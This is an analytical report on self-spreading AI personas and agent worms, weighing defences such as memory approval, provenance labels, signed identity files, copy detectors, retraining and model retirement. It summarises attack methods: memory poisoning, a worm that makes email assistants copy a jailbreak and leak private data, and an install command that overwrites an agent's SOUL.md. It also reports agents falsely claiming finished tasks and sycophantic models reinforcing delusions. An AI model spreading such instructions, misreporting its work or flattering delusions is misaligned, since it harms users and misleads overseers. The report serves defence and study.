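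A persona can also build up from memories that are each harmless on their own. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this pattern in *MemPoison* as one of three kinds of attack. They wrote 1,227 cases and ran each with and without the planted text, which reached memory through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent. Some cases used one openly harmful record, some spread the harm over several plausible records, and some planted a record that took effect only in a particular situation. With no defence, ten models gave the attacker's intended answer in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Checking records before storage worked fairly well against single harmful records and much less well against the other two kinds. The check covers one record at a time, but the harm in those two kinds appears only when the model combines several records or encounters the triggering situation.

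None of the ten models is a current leading one, and success rates in this field depend heavily on test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack's success rate of over 95 per cent at planting records came largely from idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that some attacks assume direct access to the memory store, and that another must store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. A more important limitation for personas is that these tests assume an attacker and an unwilling victim, whereas many users want the persona's memories to stay.

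### Who approves a write

ChatGPT and Claude can both save memories without asking. Claude shows a notice when it saves something on a sensitive topic, but only after the user has switched such topics on. Asking every time would interrupt people constantly, and saving less would make the assistants less useful on long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely improves agents' performance on such tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

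Asking users to approve what an assistant remembers helps only if they might refuse. Someone who regards the persona as a friend will accept every memory of it, so a confirmation box would mainly protect users who hadn't noticed that a persona was forming.

The case for limits is stronger for agents, because identity files should change less often than an agent's daily notes and most owners don't want their agent to acquire new aims. A framework could let the agent write its notes freely but require it to ask the owner before changing SOUL.md or AGENTS.md. The owner would still have to answer a fair number of requests, especially at first. Shapira and colleagues revised an instruction about checking email for several days before it worked, after the first version led the agent to answer the same messages repeatedly.

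### Recording where a memory came from

A system that can't tell whether a memory is true can still record where the memory came from. Aegis labels a user's own messages as trusted, and web pages and tool output as untrusted. To find memories relevant to a question, it scores each one for similarity in meaning, adds a term for trust, and retrieves those with the highest totals.

Karunanidhi found that the defence depends on the size of the trust term. At the original setting, a trusted memory could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was below 0.175. The false memories were phrased like the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, and the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then raised the trust term until untrusted memories lost 0.245 points. Since similarity contributes at most 0.45 points, an untrusted memory now needed a similarity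 lead of about 0.54 (0.245 ÷ 0.45) to outrank a trusted one.

The new setting stopped the false memories but also blocked useful ones. Accuracy rose from 32 to 70 per cent when most untrusted memories were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, Aegis retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. An assistant that researches the web for its user would have much the same problem. Karunanidhi proposes reserving places among the retrieved memories instead of deducting points, but has not built this.

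Labels can also get lost. In an example from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), an agent reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later the note looks like the agent's own memory, and nothing connects it to the page. A system can avoid this by keeping the original label whenever the agent rewrites the information, but it then needs a way to start treating useful information from the web as trusted. The paper criticises the closest earlier defence for not providing one.

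These labels would mark a persona's spore as trusted, because it arrives in the user's own message, which is the most trusted channel. A provider would need finer labels that separate what users type from what they paste or import, and that mark what the assistant wrote about itself. The provider could then leave the assistant's self-descriptions out of new conversations and keep the facts about the user. ChatGPT already lists some of the sources behind a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

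### Stored text that works as an instruction

Gemini accepts both facts about a user, such as "I don't own a car", and standing instructions, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes". Google uses the vegetarian request as an example of what to save. OpenClaw's identity files consist largely of standing instructions, and OpenClaw gives every line in them the same authority, whether the owner wrote it or the agent added it after reading a stranger's message.

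Zhang and colleagues tested how far instructions can spread this way. They ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, with four models and a simulated messaging channel. In 64.5 per cent of 1,800 trials, an agent saved instructions from another agent, acted on them after a restart and then passed them on. When agents restated the instructions in their own words, the text became vaguer and less authoritative with each hop from one agent to the next, and chains averaged three hops out of a possible five. Instructions passed on as fixed files kept their wording.

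Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in real use, because people would notice odd requests and some owners tighten the default settings. They also didn't test Claude, which many OpenClaw users run.

They propose several defences but did not test them, and each would cost legitimate users something:

- **Separated privileges.** The framework would keep the owner's configuration apart from incoming messages, so that a message could inform the agent but not command it. A colleague's reasonable request in a group chat might then have to wait for the owner.
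- **Integrity checks on configuration files.** A scanner would examine each change, and the framework would load the file only if it carried a valid signature made with the owner's credentials. The owner would have to keep the signing key safe and sign every legitimate change.
- **Review of add-ons.** The marketplace would inspect add-ons before offering them and run them with limited permissions. New add-ons would appear more slowly, and a reviewer could still miss harmful instructions of an unfamiliar kind.

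A chatbot provider could apply the same idea by allowing stored text to describe the user but not to define the model's identity. Users would lose some custom characters, as they would if the provider banned storing them. Classifiers can separately look for instructions to copy or repost text, which are a narrower target.

### When memories expire

Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Standing instructions, however, stay until the user removes them. Claude's memories can outlast the conversations they came from. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

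Shorter limits would make everyone repeat themselves and would do little against a persona in daily use, because each conversation creates fresh memories of it. *SMSR* (2026) cites an experiment in which 10 planted entries in a store of 110, or 9 per cent, made up 48 per cent of what the agent retrieved, and it notes that legitimate memories dilute such attacks. Shorter limits could therefore even make the problem worse if they deleted old facts about a user's work and family while the persona kept renewing its own entries, because the persona would then make up a larger share of the remaining memories.

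Expiry works better when the user chooses it for a single conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can still use existing ones unless the user selects the unpersonalised option before starting. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them for training. These chats suit someone who wants to try a seed out of curiosity, but the user has to think to open one first.

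### Getting back to a clean state

A user who wants to be rid of a persona should first open a chat without personalisation. If the persona appears there as well, stored memory isn't the cause. If it doesn't, the user has to clear every place that still holds its text:

- In ChatGPT, that means the saved memory, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, library files, connected apps and, for a persona, the custom instructions. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes references less frequent. Switching memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches it on again.
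- In Claude, "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those from projects, while "Pause memory" keeps them. Searching past chats has its own switch, so the user should turn that off too or delete the chats in question.
- In Gemini, the user has to delete the chats and the standing instructions. If a connected app also holds the text, Google advises disconnecting it as well, because Gemini could otherwise find the information again.

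A full reset also deletes everything useful the assistant had learned about the user. Selective deletion avoids this but takes patience, and one missed file can bring the persona back. A provider could make removing the persona easier with a button that restores memory to an earlier date. ChatGPT already offers version history for saved memories on some plans. If the provider rolled back memory without asking, it would remove something the user may value, and the user might move the persona to a competitor.

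An agent's owner needs a copy of its identity files from before the trouble began, stored where the agent can't write to it. Zhang and colleagues' integrity check would fall back on such a copy automatically. Restoring it erases whatever the agent has legitimately learned since then, unless the owner goes through the differences line by line. The owner should inspect the files personally, because agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

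### Copies that the provider can't reach

Memory settings don't stop users from keeping a spore in a document and pasting it into a new conversation. Providers have also made it easier to switch between assistants. Google's *Make the switch* describes a tool that gives users a prompt for their old assistant. The assistant writes a summary of their preferences, which they then paste into Gemini. Users can also import whole chat histories in files of up to 5 gigabytes, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Claude also has an import feature, though Anthropic warns that it may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

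These tools let people switch providers without starting again, and removing them would inconvenience many users to hinder a few personas. It would make more sense to apply the same rules to imported text as to new memories. A user who is attached to a persona can correct it by hand if it comes out differently on the new model.

Model providers have less control over self-hosted agents, because the agents' files are on the owner's disk. A provider can refuse a request that contains text from these files, but it can't delete the files or make them expire. Only the owner or the framework's developers can add the approvals and integrity checks described above, and an owner who wants the agent to spread can remove them from open-source code.

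At stage 1, memory limits therefore help mainly with personas that users didn't set out to keep. They can lower the reproduction number, because a persona that lasts for one conversation has less time to persuade its user to post anything. They do little about users who save spores. At stage 2, integrity checks can keep a stranger's instructions out of an agent's files, but they wouldn't stop BobClaw, Alice's agent, from copying itself, because a copied file is identical to the original and its signature is still valid.

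Memory limits also don't cut off an agent's income, because its money is in wallets and accounts and its customers pay for finished work, none of which depends on a chatbot's memory feature. A cap on the size of identity files would lower the agent's costs. In the earlier example, a cap of 10 kilobytes instead of 50 would save the agent $1.92 of its $31 a day. The agent might do worse work with less information in its context, but it could keep longer notes on disk and open them only when a job required them.

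## Detecting text that asks to be copied

A self-propagation instruction is text that causes its reader, human or model, to copy it for other readers. A chain letter, for example, contains a request to send ten copies, so ten more people receive the same request. Similar text can spread between AI assistants when the models copy it.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an example for email assistants that save incoming mail and consult it when drafting replies. Their text combines a jailbreak, an instruction to copy and a harmful task. It tells the assistant to answer the email normally, repeat everything between two markers, and then list private information from other emails. If the model obeys, its output contains the whole instruction again:

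jailbreak + copying instruction + task → jailbreak + copying instruction + task + private information

The recipient's assistant then saves the reply, and the cycle can start again.

People also copy plenty of text that contains no request to be copied, such as a meal-planning prompt they find useful. A campaign may ask supporters to copy a template letter and send it to a politician, but the copying ends there because the letter contains no request for the politician to copy it. An article may quote a chain letter without asking its own readers to pass anything on. A detector therefore has to determine whether a request to copy the text is addressed to its actual reader and whether each copy would repeat that request.

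A detector for text that asks to be copied would miss many seeds. The typical seed in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* doesn't have to ask anyone to copy it, and any encouragement to post comes later, from the persona. A provider can still look for copies of known seeds, but that takes a different method.

### Detection methods and their weak points

The simplest method is to look for the same text in many accounts. A program splits each text into overlapping runs of ten words and calculates the share of distinct runs that two texts have in common. If two copies of a 200-word seed differ by one word in the middle, they share 181 of 201 distinct runs, or 90 per cent. This method finds seeds, chain letters and copied identity files, even if they contain no request to copy, but it also flags harmless text such as popular homework prompts. Changing every tenth word of the seed, 20 words in all, reduces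 the score to zero because every run then contains a changed word.

Providers can compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar numbers. Paraphrases therefore get similar numbers, and so do translations if the model handles both languages. But an essay criticising a seed may also get numbers similar to the seed's.

Another approach compares a model's output with what the model has just read. It doesn't need a list of known texts, so it can catch a worm the first time it appears. But it works only if the copied text shows up in the output. It would miss a seed that a user pastes in, because the model answers in character and has no reason to repeat the seed. It would also miss BobClaw, the agent that copied itself to a rented server overnight, because the model only has to write a short command to copy the files,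 and the 50 kilobytes of text never appear in its output.

The detection method closest to the definition is a classifier trained on intent, which estimates whether a text asks its reader to copy it. A general language model can act as the judge, but Cohen and colleagues point out that running a model for every check adds cost and delay. A smaller classifier is cheaper, but if most of its training examples came from Spiral Personas, it might learn to detect words like "resonance" instead of requests to copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues found such language in only 22 per cent of the most successful self-spreading prompts from their automated search, and they also produced prompts that spread well without any of the usual themes. An explicit instruction to spread is a better target, because their prompts stopped spreading without one.

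A provider can also check text only when a model tries to save it to memory or send it to another agent, which leaves most conversations unchecked. This covers some self-hosted agents too, because the provider's model often writes the text that the agent saves. The most important file to check is OpenClaw's SOUL.md. In one set of tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 88 per cent of infected agents had stored the self-spreading prompt there, and those agents infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. Agents that had stored it in other files succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never properly tried.

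Developers also need to check what agents read, not only what they write. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, and that the effect of stored text depends on where the framework places it in the model's input. A line that looked harmless in a notes file may therefore need a second check when the framework loads it.

| Method | If someone paraphrases the text | If someone translates it | If a link replaces it |
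|---|---|---|---|
| Matching word sequences across accounts | Fails once few runs survive | Fails | Finds the repeated link until the address changes |
| Comparing output with input | The score falls with each changed word | Usually fails | Finds a repeated link, which is also common in ordinary answers |
| Classifier for intent | Often works if the request stays explicit | Depends on the languages it has learned | Sees only an invitation to open a page |
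| Check before saving or sending | Depends on the detector it uses | Depends on the detector it uses | Misses changes that a downloaded program makes to the file |

Rewording can also damage the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideologies along chains of up to ten agents. One about American technological dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on their Linux servers, because each agent restated it in its own words. In some chains, the agents kept passing something on just as often, even though little of the ideology was left. Many of the prompts that kept their content did so by demanding a word-for-word copy, and matching detects such copies best. A person who wants to get round a filter can reword a seed more carefully than these agents did and test that it still works.

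Links are a bigger problem because a detector that reads only the post misses what they lead to. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts for a mock religion called Crustafarianism asked agents to spread its message and run an installation command. The command overwrote the agent's SOUL.md file and memory with the religion's text, but a detector reading the post would find only an invitation and one line of code. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, their text-only prompts failed to spread. They had moderate success with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, after they added an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md. To catch this, a provider or framework has to open the link or monitor SOUL.md, and the linked page can change after it is inspected.

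Lopez also describes personas that write coded messages in emoji and alchemical symbols, which seem to serve as miniature spores. When she gave one to several models, most found similar themes but disagreed about the details. Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning, though Lopez thought one of its answers showed that the denial was false. Such messages carry little detail, and the symbols make them easy to spot. Lopez considers the alchemical triangles a good sign that a Spiral Persona is present.

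### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues built the Virtual Donkey, an early detector of self-copying prompts, to stop their own worm. It looks for replies that repeat the email they answer, because ordinary replies rarely do this and a worm has to copy itself to spread.

The researchers used the published emails of 100 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For each employee, a model replied to 50 emails, with ten stored emails as context. The researchers then repeated this with the worm in place of one of the ten, which gave them 10,000 replies, half of them from infected inputs. The detector compared each reply with each of the ten emails on three standard measures of textual overlap. It passed the highest score on each measure to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier trained on 70 per cent of the data.

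On the remaining 30 per cent, the detector caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of clean replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that these rates apply to the test data, and that the study showed such a worm to be feasible, not that one had spread through public email.

The detector did less well on material unlike its training data:

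| Unseen material | Worms caught | Clean replies wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged if the detector must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that makes the assistant talk like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worms with 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original worm in Hillary Clinton's published emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

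At its normal setting, the detector performed about as well on a new worm, but on a new collection of emails its false alarm rate was roughly eight times the headline rate. Catching the last few worms usually caused far too many false alarms. Some of the missed worms may not matter, because the team labelled a reply as infected whenever the worm was in the input, apparently even if the model hadn't copied it.

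The detector would probably raise many more false alarms on a general chatbot, because people ask chatbots to correct a letter or change one line of a program, and a good answer repeats most of what they pasted in. The researchers also didn't test the detector against attackers who adapt their text to it, and they warn that it may be vulnerable to such attacks.

A later version, DonkeyRail, catches every worm with a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent and adds between 7.6 and 38.3 milliseconds per reply, according to the project's code repository, *Here Comes the AI Worm*. The repository also describes it as robust against unseen jailbreaks and uses. DonkeyRail is therefore fast enough for routine use, but its reported accuracy is about the same as the earlier version's.

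### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider runs a detector over 10 million conversations, 100 of which contain a self-propagation instruction. The detector catches all 100 but also flags 1.5 per cent of the rest, about 150,000 conversations, so only about 1 flag in 1,500 is correct. At one minute per flag, reviewers would need 2,500 hours. With the error rates from the Clinton emails, the detector would catch 94 of the 100 and produce more than 1.2 million flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent.

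A second condition can help a great deal. Suppose the provider acts only if nearly the same text appears in at least five unrelated accounts within a week, and that 80 of the 100 real cases meet this condition but only 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms does. That leaves 80 real cases and 150 false ones. About 35 per cent of the flags are now right, and a reviewer can get through them in under four hours. The general rule is:

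new odds = old odds × (share of real cases that meet the condition ÷ share of false alarms that meet it)

In the example, the odds of 1 to 1,500 improve by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.001, or 800.

The result depends heavily on how often harmless text repeats, and popular templates repeat a lot. If 1 in 100 false alarms met the five-account condition, 1,500 would remain and only 5 per cent of the flags would be correct. Reviewers would still save time, because they could judge a template once and clear every copy. However, the provider does nothing until a text reaches its fifth account, and it misses the 20 cases that never meet the condition.

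Papadopoulos and colleagues did a similar analysis of 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which halved the number of posts, and then searched for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul". This left about 35,000 posts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged about 2,000 of them, fewer than 6 per cent, to be real attempts at spreading something. Nobody knows how many attempts used other words.

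They then looked for related posts by links and distinctive names, by shared runs of ten words, and by embeddings, and found essentially the same clusters each time. In the most prominent cluster, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum and to append the full invitation to everything they posted in future. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular rate, had written most of these posts, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. One person was probably running all seven as bots, so a provider that counted accounts would have overestimated how widely the invitation was spreading between independent agents. To decide which accounts are unrelated, providers therefore need evidence from outside the text, such as shared payment details or matching activity times.

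### Matching the response to the evidence

The mildest response is for the model to ignore the instruction and keep helping the user. For example, it can summarise or translate a chain letter without obeying it. A wrong flag then does the user little harm, so a provider could do this for all 150,000 conversations in the example.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They added a paragraph to each agent's SOUL.md that described "mind viruses" and told the agent to refuse any request that it was also supposed to pass on. The four prompts they tried had spread well without the warning, but none spread with it. They then ran their automated search against the warning for 15 generations, with more than 150 candidates, and no prompt got past the first new agent. The search used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the team doesn't rule out that a better jailbreak would work. The warning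 could also make an agent refuse a reasonable request, such as one to tell other agents about a new deadline and ask them to pass it on. Training can give a model the same caution without a paragraph in every file.

Warning the user makes sense when a person is about to send the text anyway. The Virtual Donkey shows an alert and leaves the decision to the user. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent, someone whose assistant drafts 100 emails a week would see one or two false alarms, which is tolerable, though people may start to click past them. A warning is less useful to someone devoted to a persona. If the persona has already told them that others want to suppress it, they may take the warning as proof.

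Blocking a memory write may remove something the user wanted, so the provider should have stronger evidence to do it. A reasonable rule is to block text that asks for further copies and is about to enter an identity file or a standing instruction. The product should show the user what it blocked and offer to restore it.

Human review is best kept for texts that appear in several unrelated accounts, and even then review alone may be too slow. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected email assistant in its experiments compromised 20 others within one to three days. The provider should therefore hold the relevant memory writes and outgoing messages until the reviewer decides.

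### Privacy, fiction, religion and research

To find repeated text, a provider has to keep some record of what people write in private. It can store hashes, which are codes calculated from each run of words, and delete them after a week. Hashes don't make the text anonymous, because anyone who has them can check whether a user pasted in a particular prayer or manifesto. A better approach would be to store hashes only for text that another detector has flagged, and to show reviewers only the shared passage. In the example above, the provider would still be keeping records on 150,000 innocent conversations.

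Novelists and game designers have good reasons to write about self-copying machines. In their text, the request to be copied is usually meant for a character, so the model can write the scene and the provider doesn't need to act. But exempting anything labelled as fiction would leave a large gap, because role-play is a common way to get a model to accept such instructions. The jailbreak in Cohen and colleagues' worm, for example, opens by announcing a role-play. It is more sensible to check where the text is going, so that a model can put a cursed letter in a story but an agent doesn't copy the letter into SOUL.md.

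Many religions ask believers to spread the faith, and some prayers circulate with a request to share them. Lopez calls the personas' shared beliefs quasi-religious, and some people hold them sincerely. A provider that judged the doctrine would be deciding which faiths are legitimate. It should instead apply the same rule to a prayer, an advertisement and an appeal to save whales, and let people share what they choose. The rule should only stop models from copying text because the text tells them to. If an owner wants an agent to evangelise, that seems acceptable as long as the owner is identifiable and the agents that receive the message can still ignore it.

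Researchers need to handle text that asks to be copied. Cohen and colleagues printed their worm in full, and Lopez offers to archive the personas of users who realise that the relationship is unhealthy. A detector that matches known text will flag both kinds of work. Providers can approve research accounts and exclude them when counting how many unrelated accounts contain the same text. Providers should still keep the text out of the memories of agents with access to the open internet, because approved researchers make mistakes and other people may pose as researchers.

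### Slowing spread without touching money

Detection reduces the chance that someone who comes across a seed or a worm ends up with a working copy. In the example, a provider that blocked every case meeting both conditions would stop 80 per cent of the seeds and worms. By the threshold given earlier, that would end the spread of any text with a reproduction number below 5, as long as nobody rewords it or takes it to another service.

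Detection does much less against an agent that already has money, because such an agent can rent a server and copy itself without persuading anyone. Like memory limits, detection doesn't affect the agent's funds or customers. The model provider may recognise the identity files when the new copy first sends them to the model, and refuse the request, but the agent can then reword the files or buy inference elsewhere. The provider may still identify a reworded copy from patterns in its account traffic, but only while the copy keeps using that provider.

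An agent that runs its own model never sends its text to a provider. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm tested inside a closed virtual network. It ran on a locally hosted language model, so no provider could read its messages, and it adapted its attack to each machine, so there was no fixed message to match.

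## Retraining, rerouting and retiring susceptible models

The same text can bring out an "awakened" character in one model and a polite correction from another, so a provider can change the model instead of detecting the text that starts a persona. From mildest to most severe, it can train the model further, send some conversations to a different model, or withdraw the model. OpenAI did all three with GPT-4o.

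Changing the model can greatly reduce spread. In the earlier example, where the reproduction number was 1.5, retraining that cut the chance per exposure from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the reproduction number to 0.5. The provider wouldn't have to recognise any seeds to do this.

### Testing a model for susceptibility

A provider should test whether a model flatters users and endorses their false beliefs (sycophancy), whether it adopts awakened personas, and whether it then encourages users to spread them. Most published tests focus on sycophancy and delusion.

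The best-known test is Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech. One model plays a curious, credulous user and talks to the tested model for 20 turns. GPT-5 then marks each reply for behaviours such as sycophancy, reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. In 2025, according to The Decoder, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 out of 100 for safety, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

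Paech's test runs through the API, but most people use an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran the same 14 scenarios through the API and in ChatGPT, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed almost twice as much as it had in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. One API model also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. A provider therefore has to test the actual product and retest it after every update. The test should include memory, which Kirgis and colleagues excluded by using temporary chats.

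Twenty turns is also short, given that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that affectionate and intimate exchanges were associated with extremely long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from the real chat histories of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. The tested model reads an extract that ends with one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model scores that reply for 16 behaviours. The extract then continues with the original chatbot's reply, so the tested model's answers never change what follows.

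This design shows whether a model will join in a delusion that another model has already encouraged, but not whether it would have started one. It resembles pasting an old conversation with a persona into a new chatbot.

In the main test, with extracts of up to 20 messages, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 16 per cent of the time. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had done so 86 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked extracts in which the original replies were harmful, and a second attempt at the same message will often be milder, so the gap between 86 and 50 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4o had improved.

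Newer models weren't always better. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32 per cent, well below GPT-4o, so a provider should test a replacement rather than assume it is less susceptible.

Each additional 100 messages of conversation history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for similar replies earlier in the conversation. With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent. The scoring model's labels matched human labels only 78 per cent of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

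The researchers who had a persona specify its own successor use a more direct test for awakened personas. They show a model seven descriptions of what it might be, including the awakened persona, and ask it to rate each from −2 to +2. The score is the awakened persona's rating minus the average of the other six. The test is quick, but a model that rates the persona highly may still not adopt it in conversation.

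A provider can also monitor a model's internal state. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far that state has moved from the model's usual assistant character. The models were especially prone to drift when users pressed them about consciousness. In one conversation, a user kept telling Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, that it was more than pattern matching, and the model began to reinforce that belief. When the researchers capped the drift, the model's replies were more measured.

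Neither Spiral-Bench nor the test by Kirgis and colleagues scores a model for urging users to spread a persona. A provider could measure this by using known seeds in conversations of several hundred messages and counting the replies in which the model suggests posting its words, writing a seed or saving the persona for use elsewhere. The provider should count unprompted suggestions separately from help the user requested, because any capable model can write a seed when asked.

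### Further training

Training can make a model susceptible as well as correct a model that already is. In one common method, the developer has the model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the reply.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

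OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on 25 April and noticed a problem by Sunday the 27th. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Before the release, automated test results had looked good and a small group of users had liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI has since promised to let personality problems block a launch and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

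The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* draws on New York Times reporting to give a less favourable account, in which an internal team warned about sycophancy but managers overruled the team because they considered engagement more important.

The reversal probably did little to limit the spread of personas. Lopez dates the sharp increase in cases to the start of April, about three weeks before the update, so OpenAI restored a version on which personas were already spreading.

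OpenAI made a more deliberate attempt in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had clinicians review them, trained GPT-5 accordingly and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians took part. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

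OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 93 per cent in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51 to 98 per cent in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI had built both tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low.

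The clinicians' own comparison suggests a smaller improvement. They found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o in the mental health conversations and 42 per cent fewer in the conversations about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. By October, it estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It published no comparable figure for awakened personas or for models encouraging users to spread them.

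Everyone who uses a retrained model gets the new behaviour, including novelists and people who liked the old tone. In January 2026, OpenAI was still trying to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", and training a model to flatly deny that an AI could have experiences might produce more of them. *The Assistant Axis* argues for nuanced answers instead. It treats the replies in its Qwen example as flattery of the user's beliefs rather than a genuine examination of the question.

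### Sending some conversations to another model

A provider can leave a model in place and send only certain messages to another. A program called a router selects which model will answer, based on the conversation, and the reply appears in the same chat. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

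Users of GPT-4o soon noticed the switching. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system switched models one message at a time, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 3 October, OpenAI made the newly trained GPT-5 Instant the usual destination for sensitive queries. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it handles them as well as the slower reasoning model. OpenAI later stopped sending sensitive queries to its reasoning models, partly because it considered GPT-5.2 Instant better at handling them, according to Gizmodo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI also removed the general router for free users and $5 subscribers. Gizmodo describes the removal as a way to save money.

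A router that diverts a message by mistake usually does little harm, since the user gets one reply in a different voice. The provider can therefore accept more false alarms than if it blocked messages. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A router that caught all of these and misdirected 1 per cent of the rest would divert about 100 ordinary messages for each relevant one, which may be tolerable.

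Signs of distress are an unreliable way to detect personas, because a user who is delighted with an awakened persona may show none. To interrupt personas, a provider would need to look for the persona's claims about itself, and would then also reroute some conversations that are only fiction.

The second model also has to read the conversation so far, including everything the persona has written. Results from Moore and colleagues suggest that a long history will weaken its resistance. Giving the model a summary without the persona's self-descriptions could help, but the summary might omit details that matter to someone in distress.

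If a user discovers by chance that they have been switched to another model, the switch, like a warning, can seem to confirm a persona's claim that others want to suppress it. Visibly notifying users at each switch would be more honest than telling them only when they ask, but they would also learn exactly which messages to reword.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
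| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the sycophantic update |
| 27–29 April 2025 | OpenAI changes the standing instructions, then restores the previous version |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT; OpenAI soon restores it for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI begins testing the router for sensitive conversations |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in custom GPTs on business and education plans |
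| 16 February 2026 | Scheduled end of the chat version in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Access through those custom GPTs ends |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the remaining dated text versions in the API |

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after an uproar over GPT-5, Fortune (2025) reported. Some paying users had told the company that they needed time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults.

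OpenAI (2026) said it was ending that access mainly because newer models had the adjustable personality users had asked for and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement doesn't mention psychological harm. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to push users towards safer models. A judge had also just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users.

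The 0.1 per cent figure makes the group seem smaller than it was. The Decoder notes that it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also a share of all users, many of whom couldn't select the model because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

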